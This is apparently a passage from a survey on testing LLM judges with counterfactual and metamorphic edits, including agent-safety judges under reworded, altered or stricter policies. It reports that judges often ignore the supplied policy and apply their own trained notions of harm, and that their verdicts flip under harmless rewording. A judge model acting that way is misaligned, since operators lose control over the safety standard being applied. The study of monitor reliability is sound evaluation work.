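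The correct verdict after an edit also depends on the starting verdict. Deleting the council's "in May" from the evidence in the last row makes the correct verdict "refuted", but the same deletion in the first row makes it "not enough evidence". The expected result therefore has to specify the exact verdict for each pair, not just require a change.

Extra verdicts also make sensitivity (R) easier to inflate. A judge that picks one of k verdicts at random changes its verdict with probability 1 − 1/k and is right about both members of a pair with probability 1/k². With four verdicts, guessing therefore gives an R of 75%, though the judge is right about both members only about 6% of the time. With two verdicts, the figures are 50% and 25%.

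Judges don't always use the additional verdicts when they have them. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims with all four verdicts. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but contains a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

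The panel chose a side on 28 of the 150 claims labelled as conflicting (18.7%). Four individual judges did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The individual judges' prompt contained a detailed description of the conflicting verdict, an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side and three demonstrations, so a shorter prompt might produce more of these errors. The judges also chose a side at similar rates when the correct label was "not enough evidence", so the failure extends to missing evidence, although Xu's name for it refers to conflicting evidence.

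Some of these apparent errors may be defensible. If a reader takes the claim about masks to be about people in general, "refuted" is a sensible verdict. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well overall (kappa = 0.619), but nobody has published their agreement on the conflicting class alone. Xu started an independent check of these labels but did not complete it.

To find out whether the judges could recognise the conflicts, Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers met validity conditions set in advance recognised a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side. They reported one in fewer than 12% of the cases where choosing a side had been correct, so they were not just agreeing with the question. Xu concludes that the judges can recognise the conflict but do not act on it. However, the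 result shows only that they can recognise it when asked, and they may not have done so when they gave the original verdict. A direct question may make a judge look for something it had missed, as detailed checking instructions did for reviewers of research papers.

Removing clauses could give better evidence about the original verdict. Suppose a judge returns "refuted" for the conflicting evidence about the bridge. The tester deletes the council's "in May" in one variant, which makes "refuted" correct, and the engineer's log in another, which makes "supported" correct. If the judge gets both right, it responds to the log and can use the council's date when nothing contradicts it, so its error is in how it combines the two. If it returns "not enough evidence" for the second variant, it probably never treated the council's date as support.

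A fix for this error needs testing on one-sided evidence too. When Xu had the judges break each claim into parts before deciding, they wrongly chose a side less often, but part of the reduction came from judges that now labelled one-sided evidence as conflicting. A test with only conflicting evidence would have counted the whole reduction as an improvement.

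## Judges of agent safety given a reworded or altered policy

The judges in the last section sometimes ignored the supplied evidence or reference answer and relied on what they had learned in training. A judge of agent safety may likewise ignore the policy, the written rules that define safe behaviour. A tester can check this by editing the policy while keeping the transcript of the agent's session fixed.

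### One clause, reworded and changed

Suppose the policy for the agent that tidies laptops contains the clause "The agent must not delete files unless the user has confirmed." The table gives the correct verdicts on two sessions under this clause and under three edited versions of it.

| Clause in the policy | User confirmed the deletion | User did not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent must not delete files unless the user has confirmed." | pass | fail |
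| "If the user has confirmed, the agent may delete files. Otherwise it must not." | pass | fail |
| "The agent must not delete files." | fail | fail |
| "The agent may delete files whether or not the user has confirmed." | pass | pass |

The second clause rewords the first. The third and fourth change what the policy requires, but each reverses the correct verdict on only one of the two sessions. As with the adapted health criteria, a tester therefore can't expect every verdict to change.

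A judge that ignores the policy and passes any deletion the user confirmed would be right about both sessions under the first two clauses, so it would pass the rewording test. It would return the same verdicts under the other two clauses and miss both changes. Human labels made under the original clause would not reveal the problem, because the judge's fixed rule happens to match that clause.

### Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning

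In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie gave judges rewritten versions of a policy that covers six kinds of violation, including consequential actions that the user did not verify. The next table applies their kinds of rewrite to the file clause.

| Rewrite | File clause after the rewrite | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Unless the user has confirmed, the agent must not delete files." | same |
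| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from deleting files unless the user has confirmed." | same |
| Exception moved | "If the user has confirmed, the agent may delete files. Otherwise it must not." | same |
| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid deleting files unless the user has confirmed." | slightly different |
| Safe behaviour first | "Deleting files after the user confirms is safe. Deleting them without confirmation is unsafe." | slightly different |
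| Irrelevant metadata | the original clause with a version number and a review date | same |

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six points, including the force of the obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict in doubtful cases. A rewrite of the first three kinds was accepted only if every annotator found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed. A language model wrote replacements for the rest until those passed too.

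Some accepted kinds of rewrite may still change the meaning slightly. In one published example, the original clause forbids sharing private information without "verified authorization", while the synonym version requires "confirmed consent". These differ because an employer can authorise the release of a record about someone who has not consented to it.

Of the 500 human-labeled transcripts, 300 came from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges each received 200 or 300. Each judge also assessed each of its transcripts three times under the unchanged policy, at a temperature of zero. The table gives the repeat baseline from these runs and the excess flips left after Weng and colleagues subtracted it.

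| Judge | Repeat baseline | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception moved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

According to the abstract, rewrites that preserved the policy's content flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline. That is DeepSeek's figure for moving an exception (interval 3.2% to 14.6%), but the highest figure in the results is Gemini's 10.4% for the syntax rewrite. Over all three rewrites, the excess over the baseline was statistically significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini.

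Subtracting the repeat baseline probably makes noisy judges look too stable. Weng and colleagues take the majority of three repeated verdicts as the judge's normal verdict and appear to count flips against it, but their baseline compares single runs with each other. If a judge departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time, two single runs will differ 18% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. A rewrite that has no effect on the judge would then seem to reduce flips by 6 points. This could explain why GPT-5.4-mini's excess on R-Judge was −2.9%, with an interval entirely below zero. The two judges with the highest baselines also have the lowest excess, so GPT-5.6-sol may be more sensitive to rewording than its −0.8% suggests.

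Adding irrelevant metadata (version numbers and review notes) changed 2.5% to 10.5% of each judge's verdicts on 200 transcripts. Those figures include chance variation, but chance alone wouldn't favour one direction, and across the four smaller judges 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe while only 8 changed the other way. For GPT-5.4-mini the counts were 16 and 5, so the metadata alone would have lowered the share of sessions judged safe by 5.5 percentage points.

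### Flips on unambiguous cases

ASSEBench has two human labels for each transcript, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. They classify a flip as unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case after a rewrite that preserves the meaning. For the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of all flips were unreasonable. The range was 15% to 34% without the rewrites that moved exceptions, a change that may draw attention to a particular obligation.

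These percentages are shares of flips, not of all verdicts, and they depend on the mix of cases. Three of the five main kinds of rewrite preserve the meaning. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench cases were clear, compared with two thirds for Haiku and DeepSeek. If flips were spread evenly across cases and rewrites, 30% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips and 40% of the other two judges' would count as unreasonable. The observed shares were 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's flips were therefore spread about evenly, while the other two judges had fewer flips on clear cases than an even spread would produce.

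An unreasonable flip can also correct an error. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but the judge labels the session unsafe in all three runs under the original policy. Moving an exception in the policy changes the verdict to safe, which seems right, though the flip still shows that the judge is unreliable.

### Changing how strict the policy is

The study also changes what the policy requires. Under the strict version, which uses words such as "any" and "no exceptions", the judge must choose unsafe when in doubt. The lenient version covers the same six violations but requires them to be clear or significant, and the judge should lean towards safe in borderline cases. Across the five judges, switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

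In Weng and colleagues' tests, switching the policy from strict to lenient changed more than four times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite for every judge. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to changes of wording as to changes of substance and can't tell them apart. The gap is narrower for small changes of substance. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9% for Haiku and 6.1% for Gemini, similar to those two judges' results for rewording.

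A more serious problem appears when the strict-to-lenient changes are split by type of case.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, 150 clear cases | Verdicts changed, 50 ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Human annotators gave the clear cases the same label under both standards, so a judge that changed its verdict on one disagreed with the human label under one of the two policies. On the ambiguous cases, where the human label did change, the judges changed their verdicts only slightly more often than on the clear ones. They seem to have become more lenient in general, without distinguishing the sessions that the new policy affected. The comparison is imperfect because the study's two policies differ from the standards the ASSEBench annotators used.

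### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

The Policy Invariance Score (PIS) combines three measures:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]).

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the expected direction, and U is the share of all flips that are unreasonable. For GPT-5.4-mini, the calculation is

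1 − 5 × (0.4 × 0.011 + 0.3 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.18) ≈ 0.70.

Haiku scored 0.47, DeepSeek 0.28 and GPT-5.6-sol 0.54. Gemini often returned malformed answers, so its score is between 0.03, if every malformed answer to a rewritten policy counts as a flip, and 0.41, if none does.

U accounts for almost 90% of GPT-5.4-mini's deduction and all of GPT-5.6-sol's, so the score mostly measures how flips are distributed. If a judge stopped flipping on ambiguous cases but kept its few flips on clear ones, it would become more stable, yet U would rise and its score could fall. The score also depends on the mix of cases, so a judge whose flips were all random noise would score about 0.55 on GPT-5.4-mini's sample and 0.40 on Haiku's.

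D adds little, because it measures only the direction of the changes. A judge that labelled every session unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would get a perfect D. The twentyfold gap between 0.70 and 0.03, which the paper emphasises, also means little, because Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero. With a multiplier of 1, the same two scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

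The Judge Card is more useful than the score because it reports the components separately, so readers can ignore the score and look at the measure they need. The card lists the model version and test date, the policy and transcripts, the output settings, the repeat baseline, and the excess flips for each kind of rewrite, with their intervals. It also gives the strict-to-lenient changes in each direction, the breakdown of flips, and the number of malformed answers.

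A card applies only to the policy used in the test. Under a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, taking it from the smallest among the four smaller judges to the largest, while Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. DeepSeek's PIS rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Even under the original policy, DeepSeek's PIS was 0.48 when the researchers repeated the test later, perhaps because its provider had updated the model.

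### Changing the definition of safety

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether judges follow a definition of safety that conflicts with their own. The 13 judges, three of them trained specifically to classify safety, assessed users' requests to chatbots rather than agents' sessions. The base definition covers five categories, including self-harm and misinformation, and treats neutral information about these topics as safe.

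One altered definition made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five categories unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges made at most about a third of the changes needed.

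Removing the base definition hardly affected accuracy. Three rewordings of the prompt also left most judges' accuracy about the same, although individual verdicts may still have changed. These judges look much like the imaginary one that ignored the file clause, since they do well with a familiar definition, however it is worded, and badly with an unfamiliar one.

The researchers checked whether the judges could follow an unusual definition of safety at all. They declared any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe, and most judges correctly classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. But when the same definition required them to label harmful requests safe, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, were wrong on 15% to 45% of them. The judges seem to struggle mainly when a definition contradicts what they already treat as harmful.

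Asking judges to answer "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the definition. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to removing the idea of safety, but the new prompt also stated each topic's rule more explicitly. A prompt with the same layout and the original labels would separate the two explanations. The additional verdict changes were not always correct. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about chance level on their balanced measure.

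The results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed up to 71% of their verdicts. The difference may be partly because the strict and lenient policies told the judge which way to lean in doubtful cases, which is easier to follow than a new rule about one category. That can't be the whole explanation, because judges also failed to follow the definition that tightened all five categories at once. Both sets of judges had trouble identifying which cases the change affected, as Weng and colleagues' judges changed many verdicts that should have stayed the same, while the others kept many that should have changed.

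### New facts about the request

Alloula and colleagues also gave judges facts they were unlikely to know. They collected 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024 and supplied an explanation of each new term. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.06. Shuffled explanations that belonged to other requests had no notable effect. In the multilingual set, where the judges probably knew most of the terms already, the right explanations did not consistently help.

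An explanation does not change the correct verdict, so a low rate of change here is not necessarily a fault. One request is about why people online keep writing "learn Chinese", which is slang for telling a poor player that he may end up in a Chinese league. No judge changed its verdict when given the explanation, which is correct for any judge that had already labelled the request safe. The experiment shows that judges can use new facts about a request, even though they tend not to apply a new definition of safety.

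### Removing one rule

*LPG* (2026), a paper on models that check text against a policy, tests a smaller change. It creates counterfactuals by deleting only the violated rules from the policy and leaving the text unchanged, so that the correct verdict changes from violation to safe. The verdict followed the change in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for its reasoning version and 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this task. Qwen3-4B's figure may include texts that it had already labelled safe, since it detected violations poorly even with the full policy.

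DynaGuard's result suggests that training a model to detect violations can make it less responsive to the rules. Two recent systems try to prevent this by training on the same material under different policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) keeps an agent's session fixed while permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions change. *SingGuard* (2026) relabels each sample under an edited policy and includes edits that leave the correct label unchanged.

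### Comparing agents by safety score

Zhang (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that rewording a judge's prompt, while keeping the same definition of harm, shifts some systems' scores much more than others, which could change their ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same set of answers from six chat models to 400 harmful requests under twelve such prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

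The least and most harmful models kept their ranks, but some of those in between changed order. With one prompt, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% against 5.8%), and with another it had a lower one (15.0% against 16.8%). Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. The study has no repeat baseline and no independent check that the prompts are equivalent, so some of the variation may come from noise or real differences in meaning.

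None of these studies measured how often rewording the policy changes the ranking of agents. The chat-model results still suggest that a small difference between two agents' safety scores means little if it was measured under only one wording. Benchmark developers could run the judge on the same sessions under several equivalent wordings and report the range of the difference between the agents' scores.

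Testing a judge with several equivalent wordings of a policy would not reveal that it applies its own fixed views instead of the policy. Suppose a company's policy forbids deleting files without confirmation but lets the agent show users their own stored passwords. In 100 sessions each, agent A deletes temporary files without asking in 20, and agent B always asks before deleting but shows users their passwords in 10. Under the policy, the judge should pass 80% of A's sessions and all of B's. A judge that considers deleting temporary files harmless and showing passwords unsafe would pass all of A's sessions and 90% of B's, and would wrongly rank A above B under every equivalent wording.

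To detect this, the company has to change the rules the agents differ on. It could have the judge score A's 20 sessions again under a policy that allows unconfirmed deletions, and B's 10 sessions under one that forbids showing passwords. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge's scores for these sessions reflect its own standard of safety and not the company's.

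## Generating the tests automatically and checking that they are valid

A company testing whether a judge follows its policy has to edit the policy's rules, and no ready-made test set will contain those edits. Writing them by hand is slow, and many become useless when the criterion changes. Since 2024, researchers have used language models for more of this work, and the models can now write the edits, choose what to edit and check whether the result is a valid test.

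### Checking every edit by hand

In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues used a model only to write the answers in their test set, FBI. Graduate students defined 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong unit, a missing fact or events in the wrong order. GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompts and then inserted the errors into its own answers. People compared every altered answer with the original and decided whether it deserved a lower score.

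The finished set has 2,400 cases, 516 of them harmless. Some of the harmless cases were meant to contain errors, but the checkers judged that they did not deserve a lower score. The others are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of these.

The harmless cases showed that Llama-3-70B, which would otherwise have looked like an excellent judge, was marking down nearly everything. When it graded answers with the original as a reference, it gave a perfect score to no more than 5% of the damaged answers in any of the four areas tested, but also to only 13% of the harmlessly edited ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave perfect scores to between 4% and 49% of the damaged answers, depending on the area, and to 63% of the harmless ones.

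### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the research organisation RAND released in March 2026. Given a dataset and a judge, the program generates these tests, and human checking is optional.

| Test | What the program generates | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | a response rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | verdict changes |
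| Formatting | the same text with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | same verdict |
| Paraphrase | the same content in other words | same verdict |
| Length | a longer or shorter version with the same facts | same verdict |
| Repetition | an exact copy | same verdict |
| Graded scores | new responses aimed at each score on the scale | the intended score |

In the graded-score test, the judge grades new text and a model has to supply the correct score, so the test is not metamorphic. For agent transcripts, the program adds a violation to some transcripts and removes one from others. This produces forward and reverse counterfactuals, although the edits may span several messages.

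A person can accept, change or reject each generated item. In the Harness's own experiments, reviewers changed none of the edits in the three datasets of short texts. In the fourth dataset, AgentHarm, they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts into which the program was supposed to insert a violation, mostly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered. Without the review, many of the violations used to test the judge would have been unrealistic or missing.

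The four judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model. The next table gives their average scores on the other three datasets. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to harmful requests, and PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Formatting (three kinds) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
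| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |
| Graded scores | not run | not run | 68.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting harm reliability more than changes in wording, but only their HarmBench results fit this conclusion. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of the unchanged essays and did so more often after two of the three formatting changes, so those two changes didn't harm reliability. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than formatting.

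The scores also mix accuracy with invariance, because they count how often the judge agrees with the expected label instead of with its own verdict on the original. A judge that gives an essay the wrong score, and repeats that score after someone adds blank lines, fails the formatting test even though the blank lines had no effect. (The paper also describes the repetition test as a comparison between copies. If the 37.5% was calculated that way, the judges contradicted themselves on most essays, and the formatting scores are still impossible to interpret.)

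Each dataset has only ten to sixteen items. On a ten-item test, one item changes a judge's score by ten points, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the program than for ranking judges.

On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of the 16 transcripts edited to comply but only 11 of the 16 edited to contain a violation. Gemini recognised 12 of the compliant transcripts and 14 of the violating ones. Opus may lean towards passing transcripts, but a judge equally good at both kinds would show a gap at least as large as Opus's about one time in six.

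### One edit under different criteria

The Harness applies the same tests to every judge, which assumes that an edit means the same thing under every criterion. Other test sets treat similar edits differently. Under the Harness, a verdict should stay the same when explanation is added to a response, while FBI counts doing more than the user asked as an error. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test set for judges in several languages, lengthens answers by repeating sentences and treats the longer versions as worse.

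Suppose a judge receives the minutes of a council meeting and the summary "The council approved a new library and budgeted 2 million euros for it." The tester either inserts blank lines and indents throughout the summary or adds the library's opening date, which the minutes give. The table shows what should happen to the score under four criteria.

| Criterion | Stray blank lines and indents | Opening date added |
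|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the minutes | no change | no change |
| Professional in style | lower | no change |
| Concise | no change | lower |
| Covers the main points | no change | higher |

The added date should not affect a faithfulness score, but it should lower the score for concision and raise the score for coverage. A length test that always expects no change would therefore report a fault in a good judge of concision or coverage.

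### Deriving tests from the criterion

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, October 2026) uses a model to work out which edits suit a given judge. People supply only six general requirements. One is monotonicity, meaning that a score should not move the wrong way when a text gains more of the quality the judge measures. Another is robustness to changes that should not matter.

SANE builds the tests with an agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent reads the judge's specification, its implementation and some typical inputs, then lists the abilities that the judge needs. For each ability, it applies the six requirements to produce recipes, each of which describes an edit and its expected effect on the score. The agent then writes test cases for each recipe.

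For a judge of toxicity, the agent decided that one necessary ability was recognising insults without swear words. Its recipe added belittling language to a neutral text. In one case, the text was about a neighbourhood energy programme, and the agent added a sentence comparing the local residents' association to a daycare room. The expected relation was

s′ ≥ s − t,

where s and s′ are again the scores before and after the edit and t is the tolerance for noise.

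This relation is weak because a judge that overlooks the insult gives both texts the same score and passes, although a one-clause counterfactual is meant to reveal exactly that failure. To detect it, the relation would have to be s′ > s + t. SANE also has a requirement about the range of scores a judge uses, which might catch a judge that scores everything alike but not one that overlooks only this kind of insult. If other monotonicity tests take the same form, SANE will miss much of the insensitivity found in judges of scientific claims.

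### Three conditions for a valid test

An automatically generated test can go wrong in the recipe or in the text written from it, so Ludwick and Hsiao check three conditions. In the examples here, a judge scores the library summary for faithfulness, and the minutes record that the council first budgeted 2 million euros and later raised the sum to 3 million.

| Condition | How a test can fail it |
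|---|---|
| A: the recipe and its relation suit the judge | the recipe says that stray blank lines should lower the score |
| Z: the text realises the edit | the recipe asks for a different number, but the model only rewrites "2 million" as "two million" |
| I: the relation holds for this text | the model changes 2 million to 3 million, which the minutes also support |

Each condition has the value 1 if the test meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A case is valid only if J = A × Z × I = 1. The probability that a randomly generated case is valid is therefore

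Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z).

The second factor is the share of cases with a suitable recipe that also realise the edit, and the third counts only cases that meet both conditions. The product is 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987, or about 0.57, for SANE and 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986, or about 0.61, for the Harness. SANE's recipes suited the judges more often, but its agent failed more often to write the text a recipe called for. Fixed edits such as extra blank lines are presumably easier to carry out.

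### SANE compared with the Harness

Ludwick and Hsiao used both programs to generate tests for five judges, which scored faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both programs used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 source examples. They assessed each validity condition by a vote of three GPT-5.2 runs. They checked ten cases for every suitable recipe and counted the recipe as validated if at least six were valid.

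| | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes | 133 | 35 |
| Suited to the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Validated | 77 | 21 |
| Validated and found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated if all ten cases must be valid | 22 | 14 |
| Of those, found a fault | 8 | 7 |

The Harness's 35 candidates are seven recipes applied to each of the five judges. SANE produced 3.7 times as many validated recipes, but only because it started with 3.8 times as many candidates. About the same proportion passed validation, 58% for SANE and 60% for the Harness. The advantage is still useful, since nobody had to write the additional recipes.

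SANE found faults in all five judges, while the Harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. This is the best evidence for tailoring the tests, and it held when Ludwick and Hsiao required five or eight valid cases instead of six. The total number of faults is weaker evidence, because the two programs found almost the same number of recipes with faults when all ten cases had to be valid.

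A recipe counts as having found a fault if a single valid case violates its relation, and each judge scored each input only once. Suppose 5% of cases violate the relation because of noise or because GPT-5.2 wrongly approved them. A recipe with eight approved cases would then appear to find a fault 34% of the time even if the judge had no real weakness. For SANE, 40% of recipes appeared to find a fault. The relations' allowance for noise should remove some of these violations, and repeated runs would show how many remain.

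Both programs ran without human review. That is a fair way to compare two automatic methods, but it omits a step that greatly improved the Harness's agent transcripts. Even if people had repaired every test, though, the Harness would have had 35 validated recipes, fewer than half of SANE's 77.

### Ranking judges by their test results

More tests are useful only if they distinguish good judges from bad ones. Ludwick and Hsiao checked this with 11 judge models and FaithBench, a set of summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For each model, they calculated how well its scores separated the two groups in 777 examples. They then ranked the models twice, once by this measure and once by the share of generated tests they passed. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for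 the Harness.

With only 11 models, the rough 95% intervals for these figures are wide, from 0.50 to 0.96 for SANE and from −0.55 to 0.67 for the Harness. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

SANE also had more cases, 165 compared with the Harness's 55. Most models had similarly high pass rates on the Harness, so a few cases could change how it ranked them. Repeatedly drawing 55 of SANE's cases at random would show how much of its advantage remains with equal numbers.

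The mix of tests may explain more of the gap than the tailoring does. Apart from repetition and graded scores, the Harness has three formatting tests, two length tests, a paraphrase test and a label flip. If these are the seven recipes in the comparison, only the label flip measures sensitivity, and the other six measure invariance. FaithBench measures whether a judge can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, which depends on sensitivity. A judge's invariance doesn't limit its sensitivity, so there is little reason to expect a suite made up mostly of invariance tests to rank judges as FaithBench does. Comparing FaithBench separately with S and R for each suite would test this explanation.

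The researchers tested rank agreement only on faithfulness, because it was the only criterion that both programs covered and that the researchers had suitable human labels for. The result therefore doesn't show that SANE's tests of professionalism or toxicity rank judges correctly. Validity is also harder to check for those criteria, since readers may disagree about whether an edit makes a text less professional.

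### False alarms in 560,000 tests

The comparison relied on GPT-5.2 alone to classify cases as valid or invalid, and nobody checked its classifications against human ones. The largest study with such a check tested language models on ordinary tasks rather than as judges. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from 44 earlier papers. It uses 36 of them in the roughly 560,000 tests mentioned earlier, which cover question answering, sentiment analysis, inference and extracting relationships from text.

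On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, and about 62% of the violations that people examined were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For example, an edit meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, making the question hard to understand.

Other false alarms came from comparing free-text outputs. The software sometimes treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. Pass/fail judges avoid this problem, but faulty edits would still affect them. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software, reports that the proportion of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A tester therefore can't apply an average rate from another study to a new judge.

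Rerunning the tests removes noise but not faulty edits, because an edit that changes the correct answer should change a good model's output every time. Cho and colleagues reran every violating pair nine more times. Among the violations that people had examined, 46% of those caused by a faulty edit recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine ones. A tester who kept only the violations that recur in all ten runs would therefore discard a larger share of the real faults than of the false alarms.

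The tests also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues had correct labels for the original inputs, and the models were wrong on about 37% of them. The metamorphic tests reported a violation in only about a quarter of those cases. In the rest, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the output for the original input was wrong.

### The choice of verifying model

Having another model check the edits can reduce false alarms, but *Truth or Twist?* shows how much whether an edit is judged valid depends on which model checks it. Four models were asked to rewrite texts so that the correct label would change. Fifteen models, including those four, and 90 people then labelled the edited texts. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-14B's edits that appeared to have changed the label, for one editing method and 45 edits of each kind of text.

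| Who checked | News topics | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote the edits | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| BERT, fine-tuned for the task | 27% | 87% | 73% |

By BERT's labels, about a quarter of the news edits worked, while people accepted more than four fifths. All the models in the table undercounted label changes in the news articles and overcounted them in the film reviews, so adding a fixed amount would not correct their figures.

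Some edits left the correct label unclear. One turned a baseball report into a story in which a pitcher "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". A verifying model labelled it business, but much of the text was still about baseball. Cases like this may help explain why the human annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.55). The human percentages are also uncertain.

The study ranks the models by how close their overall rates of accepting edits are to the human rate. The closest models were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had no special training on the task. Fine-tuned classifiers ranked lowest, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary examples. A majority vote of all the models did not reliably help. The ranking doesn't show whether a model agrees with people on individual edits, because two checkers could both accept 84% of the edits and still disagree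 about which ones were valid.

Ludwick and Hsiao followed the first part of this advice by using GPT-5.2 to check Claude's work. Their three votes all came from the same model, so voting could remove random mistakes but not a weakness that all three runs shared. The panel also received the expected relation before judging whether it held. By the published rates, it approved about 755 of the 765 SANE cases that reached this last condition. Nearly all of them may have been valid, but a checker that tends to agree with a stated expectation would produce the same result. In the study of scientific claims, by contrast, annotators did not know which version was the original.

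Some checks don't require a model's judgment. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires that any edit that should preserve the answer leave the quantities that determine it unchanged. For edits that should change the answer, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has the model rewrite every passage that states or implies the old value. It then removes unclean edits and reports what kinds it removed, so readers can see whether the remaining cases are unusually easy.

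### How invalid pairs bias S and R

Suppose a tester of the file-deletion judge generates 200 edits meant to preserve the correct verdict and 200 meant to change it, and 10% of each kind are invalid. Then 20 of the first kind change the correct verdict, and 20 of the second kind leave it unchanged. For example, a model might try to change the verdict by adding "no, wait until Monday" to a transcript in which the agent already waits until Monday.

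The judge keeps its verdict after 95% of the edits that really preserve the correct one, and changes it after 70% of those that really change it. If it reacts in the same way to the mislabelled edits, the measured rates are

S = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885,

R = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635.

Both rates are about 0.065 too low, but the effect on the reported faults is much larger. Among the edits meant to preserve the verdict, 9 of the 180 valid ones produce a violation, and so do 14 of the 20 invalid ones, because those edits changed the case and the judge correctly changed its verdict. So 14 of the 23 reported violations of invariance (61%) are false alarms. Among the edits meant to change the verdict, there are 54 real misses and 19 false alarms, so false alarms make up only 26% of the reported misses.

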